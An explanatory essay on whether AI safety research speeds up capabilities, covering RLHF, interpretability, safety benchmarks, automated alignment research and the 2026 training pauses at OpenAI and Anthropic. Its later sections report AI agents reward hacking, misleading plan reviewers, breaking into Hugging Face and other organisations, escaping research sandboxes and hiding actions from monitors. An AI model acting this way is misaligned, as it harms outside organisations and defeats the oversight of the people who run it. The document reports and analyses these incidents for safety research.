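People worried about AI may have sped up its development through their research as well as by founding companies. Some research meant to make AI safer may also have made it more capable or easier to sell, an effect called capability spillover. Critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers helped develop and OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT.

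### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. That teaches it to continue a document, which isn't the same as answering a question. If someone types a question about France, the model may carry on with nine more questions, as in a school quiz. Developers can't easily write rules that define a good answer, but people usually recognise one when they see it. RLHF trains the model on those judgements in three steps:

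1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.
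3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, because otherwise it tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI do what people want was to have people judge its actions and train it to produce actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to fail in some ways, because people can't always tell a good result from one that only looks good. But researchers could hardly study and fix those failures before anyone had built the basic method.

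In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, used RLHF to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. An attempt to apply RLHF to language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up, and OpenAI's team finished its first such project in 2019.

The commercial value of RLHF became obvious in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained first on example answers written by people and then with RLHF. People comparing answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at doing what people asked, which is what most customers pay for, though it did not know more than the larger one. Some of the improvement came from the example answers, so the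 comparison overstates what RLHF achieved alone.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after OpenAI released it in November 2022, according to a bank's analysis quoted in the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. In those comments, Christiano's main critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. The critic thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities.

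Christiano thought imitation learning would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. In imitation learning, the developer trains a model to copy good answers directly, without a reward model. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. One user disagreed, having found ChatGPT clearly better than text-davinci-002 in conversation. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have trained the later models on newer data.

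The critic found more support in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies. One commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic called the result economically unviable. Someone replied that Microsoft had just done a poor job, since other models trained without RLHF did not repeat themselves as this one did. Another participant suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent terrible ones. That would matter a lot to a large company deciding whether it could risk a release.

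Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a different obstacle in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023. He said that outside developers had been able to use ChatGPT's underlying model for about ten months before the launch, and that OpenAI kept urging them to build something people could talk to, then eventually built it itself. If he is right, the model was ready long before the product, and much of ChatGPT's impact came from offering the model through a free, simple chat page. A commenter added that OpenAI had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots, which may be why nobody else built one first.

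This evidence suggests that RLHF explains only part of ChatGPT's success, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have done as well without RLHF. The ten-month wait also weakens the claim that RLHF research determined the launch date. If OpenAI had finished the research a few months later, it might still have launched ChatGPT in November.

### Days, weeks or months

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI from 2017 to 2020, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and so brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

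His estimates for ChatGPT as a whole were larger, and his critic's were larger still:

| Cause | Who made the estimate | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| ChatGPT's release | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | His critic | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano at first found the figure of $10 billion in extra investment totally unreasonable. But the critic was counting all AI investment, estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so the increase was between 2% and 5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought it would bring AGI forward by a week or two. The critic thought the extra money would be three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment because it would go unusually directly towards AGI, and saw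 a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would do much more damage. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and therefore with at least four to eight weeks of acceleration.

All these figures are guesses, but even the highest is far below the five years of acceleration that some people blame on the safety movement as a whole. Christiano thought the better argument against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place. Four months would rarely determine whether a safe method is ready in time. A lasting change in the number of companies racing, or in governments' willingness to regulate them, could matter more than the lost time.

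An early discovery brings later milestones forward more than a late one does only if it also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investors. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10%. Every later milestone then arrives about seven weeks sooner, whether the discovery comes now or ten years from now. Some critics argued that even small early advances do great harm because progress is exponential, but in this example exponential growth widens the gap in capability while the gap in time stays the same.

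### What the early start gained

Christiano weighs these drawbacks against what researchers learned from RLHF. Several more ambitious safety methods rely on the same techniques. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. A working system also let researchers observe failures they could previously only predict, such as a model learning to mislead the people who rate it.

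He conceded that the early start gained less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else until larger models arrived, and by then somebody would probably have developed RLHF for commercial reasons. He considered this the strongest argument against the work.

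Another commenter argued that RLHF research could not have been beneficial. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers changed nothing, and if not, they sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they gained a year of experience with it but also let companies use it a year earlier. Its inevitability limits both effects, so it isn't a reason to dismiss only one.

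Christiano also thought that avoiding RLHF would have made later progress more abrupt. People underestimate models that are hard to use and invest less in them. Once somebody makes the models easier to use, investment and capability jump, leaving less time to react. In a later discussion he illustrated this with round numbers. A discovery that makes AI look a year more advanced might bring dangerous AI only half a year closer, because making chips, building factories and training new staff still take time. People lose a year at the present stage but gain half a year at a later stage, when the systems are close to dangerous and safety researchers can study them directly. If time at the later stage is twice as valuable, the two effects cancel.

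Christiano therefore thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3 and harmful since. His opponents replied that finding new uses for existing models is itself capability progress and attracts money that might otherwise never have come. The lost half-year would be regained only if progress slowed later, and Christiano had no measurement of that.

### How much a tenth of the field can add

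Altman said in the interview that capabilities work and alignment work are "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. Commenting on the transcript, Christiano agreed that much safety work makes AI more useful, but he rejected the idea that more capable systems are therefore safer. A weak AI can't kill everyone however badly it behaves, so what matters is how safe AI is when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

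He then estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety, and none of them worried about helping capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and often have to wait for computing power. Safety researchers would add less, since they aren't trying to speed up capabilities.

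If AGI is 20 years away, speeding up progress by 1% brings it about ten weeks closer. In the two-rate model, raising the unsafe rate by 1% lowers the chance that a safe AGI comes first from 16.7% to 16.5%, and raising the safe rate by 1% cancels the loss. A tenth of the field should be able to raise the safe rate that much, unless its safety research is almost worthless. In another discussion, Christiano estimated the harm from spillover at about 1% of the value of safety work.

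These estimates depend on safety researchers having ordinary ideas. One participant objected that people who take AGI seriously produce some of the most valuable ideas, citing Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano answered that AI had advanced mainly because companies spent more on larger models, and much less because of clever ideas. He thought that when safety-minded people had accelerated AI, they had mostly done so on purpose, above all by training GPT-3. His 1% figure excludes this deliberate acceleration, so it doesn't measure the safety movement's total effect.

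Another participant accepted that researchers should care about the ratio of safety to capability, but thought they were bad at judging it, because they work under commercial pressure and can easily persuade themselves that whatever their employer wants is good for safety. This participant therefore wanted them to aim for work with as little measurable effect on general capabilities as possible. Christiano thought such a rule would hold back safety research too much. He guessed that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would do two to four times as much damage as cutting safety research by 30% evenly across all topics, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and run short of good projects.

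### Interpretability and secrecy

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, raises a similar worry. A researcher who understands how a model works may detect a hidden goal, but may also see how to build a better model. According to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a forum post critical of secrecy, Soares supports interpretability research but has asked researchers to keep it private if it could significantly advance capabilities. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research internal unless it had a particular reason to release it.

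In at least one documented case, interpretability research helped people design a new kind of language model. Researchers had found that language models contain "induction heads", components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. In 2022 the designers of H3, an alternative to the standard design for language models, turned this behaviour into a small test. Earlier alternatives did poorly on it, which helped the designers find and fix a weakness.

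That case shows that spillover happens, but not that it is large. When a participant cited H3 as a warning in early 2023, the person they were arguing with could not name any leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability.

Secrecy slows safety research as well. Researchers who can't read each other's results repeat each other's mistakes and miss chances to build on each other's work, and engineers at AI companies never see methods they might have used. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* also argues that nobody can work out how to build a safe general intelligence without learning something about how to build general intelligence. If so, a researcher who avoids every topic that could help capabilities will avoid the most promising ones. The post quotes someone involved in MIRI's secrecy who later thought it had been excessive. MIRI had feared that even its way of thinking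 might spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI, and this person no longer believed there had been enough evidence for that fear.

Another participant in a related discussion argued that if capability researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and both groups are equally good, the safety researchers could speed up capabilities by less than 10% even if they all switched to capability work. But if they stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by half.

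In the two-rate model, halving the rate of safety work does as much damage as doubling the rate of unsafe work. Secrecy that slows safety work by 5% is therefore worthwhile only if publication would have sped up unsafe work by more than 5.3%. If secrecy slows safety work by half, publication would have to more than double the rate of unsafe work. A small field can hardly have that much effect on a large one through its ordinary papers.

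This comparison is a reason against blanket secrecy, but it can also be a reason to withhold a particular result that would help capabilities a lot and safety only a little. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* defended deciding case by case. A safety researcher can keep private an idea that anyone building AGI will eventually need, continue to think about it, and discuss it openly once somebody else has published it. The commenter found these decisions stressful and never expected to know whether they had been right. Fermi's carbon measurement was an easier case, because physicists could see at once how a hostile government would use it. Researchers studying induction heads could not have been as sure that the finding would help to design H3.

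### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard scored tests. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

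A correlation between models' capability and safety scores can't show that safety research speeds up capabilities, though some critics of that research might take it as evidence. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a test of capability and 30, 45, 60 and 75 on a test of truthfulness. The correlation is perfect, but it could arise without any safety research, because larger models know more true facts. Now suppose a safety team retrains the most capable model, raising its truthfulness to 85 and leaving its capability at 80. The correlation is still 0.99, even though the team's work didn't improve capability.

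A low correlation would not rule out spillover either. Critics say RLHF made models pleasant enough to sell, which drew in money for the next generation. That could happen without changing a model's score on a test of knowledge or reasoning, so comparing benchmarks would not detect it.

If a safety score rises as companies build larger models, a donor who pays to raise it may only be buying an improvement that would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research by goals that are demonstrably separate from general progress in capabilities. The participant who had argued with Christiano for minimal spillover gave some examples. Making a model's beliefs more accurate is capability work, while making the model calibrated (right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure) or honest (reporting what it believes) is safety work. Training an image classifier to resist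 deliberately misleading pictures even tends to lower its accuracy on normal ones.

But progress on a safety goal can raise profits even if the goal is separate from capability scores. Christiano pointed out that unreliable and untruthful answers were keeping companies from using AI in many products, so fixing them would be worth a lot of money. A donor who follows the study's definition may avoid paying for progress that was coming anyway but still help a company sell its next model.

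To find out whether a safety method improves capability, researchers have to test the same model with and without it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used small open models to study ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each kind, they searched for training methods that raised several safety scores, and rejected any that significantly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods also improved a safety score that was not used in the search. These methods largely preserved capability, so safety scores can rise without the model becoming much more capable. But they checked only for losses, so a method that also improved capability would have passed.

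### Which kind of research AI will speed up first

AI agents devised the training methods that Chen and colleagues tested. As AI takes over more research, its effect on safety will depend on whether it speeds up capability research or safety research more. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post from January 2026, describes a scenario in which AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't do the same for safety research until 2032. In those two years, capability researchers would make 20 years of ordinary progress, while safety researchers would make only two years' worth. If safety research sped up first, it would gain the same advantage, and the order in which safe and dangerous AI arrive could change.

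The post's author rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors. Each rating runs from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning that AI could speed up the area most easily, and combines the author's judgement with the opinions of three AI models. The averages for each group are:

| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
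| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Little danger of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The author concludes that AI will speed up most capability research first. The forecast took about a week to make, and the author stresses that the weights are uncertain. If only the weight on computing power changed, it would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to reverse the result. But the score has no unit, so a gap of 1.24 could mean a few months or many years.

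Differences in feedback account for nearly all of the gap between the safety and capability averages. A capability researcher can usually tell within hours whether a model has become faster or better at mathematics, while someone working on alignment theory may not know for years whether an idea is right. If safety research had feedback as good as capability research does, its average would rise to 6.39, almost level with capability. The author therefore urges researchers to turn more safety problems into ones with a clear score.

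In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten kinds of misbehaviour. They read the literature, proposed training methods to reduce it, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, and the search continued for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours.

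That comparison favours the agents, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts on each problem. The best of so many attempts is also partly luck. But agents are much cheaper. Five of them working for 48 hours at the quoted $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while a person at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

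The results fit the forecast's reasoning, because all ten problems already had benchmarks. They show that AI can speed up safety research where feedback is good, but not that most safety research will have good feedback. The same kind of agent could also try to improve capability scores, and Chen and colleagues did not compare how much it would speed up safety work and capability work.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* warns that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and agents can't try hundreds of remedies if each test takes a week. One commenter expected long tasks to cause more trouble for capability researchers. Once AI handles week-long tasks well, they will need week-long tests to see whether it has improved, while many safety researchers could still learn from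 tasks that take minutes or hours. Both views may be right about different problems. A short test is enough to catch a model that flatters its users, but perhaps not one that waits for a good opportunity to deceive them.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether an AI could help make a stronger successor safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. But the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result is weak evidence about misbehaviour the audit did not cover.

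A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved retesting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer who had to approve its plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined AI might tamper with the scoring.

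Honest agents could also do harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, even without sabotage, AI could produce convincing alignment research that contains serious errors, because important parts of the work have no clear measure of success. People and other AIs might both miss these errors. Automation would then make safety research look faster without bringing a safe method any closer, and a company would build its next system in the false belief that it was safe, which is the mistake Yudkowsky warned about in 2006.

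Tools for automating safety research can also speed up capability work. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and a developer could try replacing the safety benchmarks with capability ones. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* accepts this risk but argues that such tools would still help safety more. It also suggests that a company could use a new model only for safety research for the first month. If the model made that research ten times as fast, the month would be worth ten months of ordinary work.

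## What happened when AI laboratories paused

AI companies have sometimes gained time for safety work by holding back their own models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing it for dangerous abilities and training it to refuse harmful requests. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those months and started a race over chatbots anyway.

No leading laboratory stopped when the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair objection to pausing for technical research, but governments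 could have used the six months to write rules. By the time Amodei published the essay, OpenAI and his own company, Anthropic, had each paused some training.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's first interruptions came before the year's public incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a new model, Mythos Preview, after noticing reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. By spring its staff were producing training environments, the tasks a model practises on, faster than they could check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month in April and rebuilt its review process. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security,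 reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found that its upcoming model Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and this finding as reasons for slowing down.

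Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during the pause. Engineers also isolated risky work from the internet and extended the monitoring of models in training. Staff should now pause an activity if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

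Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, after discovering that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests in which somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. In a separate British government test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and its own tests more briefly. It used the time to build a system that detects attempts to escape a test or training environment. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, although some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

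OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

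During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Because the model was already finished, halting its rollout kept it from the public but did not necessarily slow research towards the next one.

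The last delay of the year was also the longest. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next leading model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were to follow. It also reports that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

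### Anthropic's dropped pledge and the calls for pacing

Anthropic made these decisions in the same year it gave up its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew that commitment, arguing that stopping alone might leave the field to less careful developers. PC Gamer reported that the new version instead commits Anthropic to adopting safeguards and publishing safety evaluations. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

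Anthropic's August post distinguishes two kinds of pacing. A company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, or the whole field can agree on limits that stop competition from eroding everybody's standards. In February, Anthropic had given up a fixed promise of the first kind, and it now put more hope in the second. Some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. The 2023 letter had called for an immediate pause, which is a larger request.

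Amodei's September essay went further and asked companies to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

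His competitors responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. But endorsing a slowdown is easy until a company has to give something up, and the laboratories could not easily agree on a common speed. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and need government support.

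The American government has supported checks on AI more readily than a slowdown. By August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to stifle AI. These measures might help outsiders verify a slowdown, but they don't require one.

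On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI published a proposal for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Amodei similarly wants regulators to block training or deployment when capability passes a threshold without matching progress on safety, though he suggests no figures.

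Both proposals aim to change the order of events, not just postpone them. A six-month pause ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything, whereas a threshold stays in force until the safeguards exist. The difficulty is then deciding which safeguards are adequate. A weak test would let developers proceed without making them any safer, while an impossible one would amount to an indefinite ban.

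### Safety culture or a reaction to incidents

OpenAI's two pauses in training both followed an escape by its own agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Some evidence supports this. Astra played no part in the attack, and OpenAI restricted work on it under a framework for dangerous capabilities that it had adopted years before. OpenAI had also paused internal access to another model, built for long tasks, when staff saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned those failures into new tests.

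But the attack changed what OpenAI was willing to do. Before it, the company concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such runs with its more capable models. OpenAI could have made this change earlier by devoting some computing power to it.

Anthropic's April freeze is better evidence of an existing safety culture, because the company found the problem itself and no outsider was pressing it to act. Commercial motives could also explain part of the freeze. A model trained on broken tasks is likely to be a worse product, and releasing one that had learned to cheat would hurt the company more than discarding three days of training.

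Amodei says that no incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the November delay. However, in his September essay he names the Hugging Face attack as one of two developments that convinced him to seek a slower pace, and says every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it. That accident at OpenAI may therefore have contributed to Anthropic's delay four months later.

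A company also can't act on a danger it fails to see, however willing it is. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its summer incidents. It had run the audits out of concern for safety, but it learned what they had missed from the incidents. This fits the argument that visible failures lead companies to put more effort into safety. The companies' earlier safety work mattered too, because they already had staff who could investigate the failures and rules for stopping work.

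### How much time the pauses added

No pause in training lasted much longer than six weeks, and each may have delayed later systems by less time than the pause itself lasted. While the main training run is paused, researchers can prepare data, fix software and try ideas on smaller models. Amodei acknowledges that such work will make up for some of Anthropic's delay, though far from all of it. Outsiders can't measure the remaining delay because nobody knows when either company would have released its models without pausing.

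In the two-rate model, halting all unsafe work for two weeks raises the chance that a safe AGI comes first by only 0.03 percentage points, and halting it for six weeks raises the chance by 0.1 points. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. A two-year halt would raise the chance from 16.7% to 18.3% if safe work continued as usual, or to 32% if researchers were ten times as productive during that time. His case for pacing therefore depends on his claim that current models are an exceptionally rich source of insight into alignment.

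The safeguards that remain after a pause may slow development more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute that it monitors. If the supply of chips for this work were fixed, monitoring would take up one-sixth of it, equal to two months of computing per year, compared with two weeks for the August pause. OpenAI can buy more chips, and progress doesn't depend only on computing power, but counting only the days of stopped training probably misses much of the slowdown.

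Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

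Researchers don't stop during such a wait, because they can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make them twice as fast, 14 days with the old one achieve what the new one would have achieved in seven, so the wait costs seven days. The cost grows as AI takes over more of the research:

| Length of wait | New model makes research 20% faster | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
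| 14 days | 2 days lost | 7 days lost | 13 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost | 54 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost | 81 days lost |

If safety researchers can use the new model immediately, they gain the head start that capability researchers give up. The wait then changes which work comes first as well as when it happens. The suggestion that a company reserve each new model for safety research for a month would have a similar effect. But 14 days per model is a small head start, too short to finish a safety project that takes a year.

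The summer pauses slightly changed the order of work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into its secure environments first, while many other Astra projects waited. It also improved isolation and monitoring before starting its largest run. As at Asilomar, the people doing dangerous work arranged containment before resuming it.

OpenAI reports some progress on the models' own behaviour. Using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, it tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so Astra's result may not extend to unfamiliar situations. Less than four weeks after publishing the result, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour.

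An Anthropic experiment comes closer to showing what the company's April work achieved. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its environment, attack other organisations and tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several models that Anthropic had released. Removing bad environments therefore probably prevents some dangerous behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how many the company would have removed without a month's freeze, and Anthropic both ran and reported it.

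### Whether competitors filled the gap

Other companies kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra three days after Anthropic disclosed its summer pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before that pause ended.

Competitors did not wait, but these dates can't show whether anybody sped up because a rival had stopped. A company finishes most of the work on a model well before launching it, so all four launches would probably have happened without the pauses. Signs of a speed-up would include larger training runs or a transfer of chips to capability research, but companies rarely publish such details. OpenAI says its September pause carried a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals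 follow comparable safety standards.

For a few weeks in August, the leading companies seemed to be slowing down together. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no such formal agreement. The companies may have acted independently. OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered similar failures within days of each other, which would have given each a reason to stop even if it hadn't known about the other's pause.

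Competitors could see some of OpenAI's restraint while it lasted. OpenAI told Axios early in August that it was pausing some work, and its largest run was still on hold when it published the details on 18 August. Anthropic's position was less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI published those details, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its riskier training, most of which had resumed by then. The two statements are compatible if the first referred to whole models and the second to particular environments, but a competitor who heard only the first would have concluded that Anthropic was not slowing down.

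In models of pacing, a firm that expects its rival to slow down has more reason to slow down itself. Anthropic presents its November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, which gives competitors little to rely on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes that a leading company can influence others to adopt better safety practices, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's effort to lead gives others a reason to race, and that its safety practices are still far too weak to justify this.

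Independent evaluators could reduce uncertainty about what competitors are doing if every leading company admits them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, have reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs three weeks after training resumed.

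## When directing the field's attention is worthwhile

Donors usually can't pause training runs, as OpenAI and Anthropic could with their own in 2026, but they can fund work that advances safe methods more than dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this policy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002).

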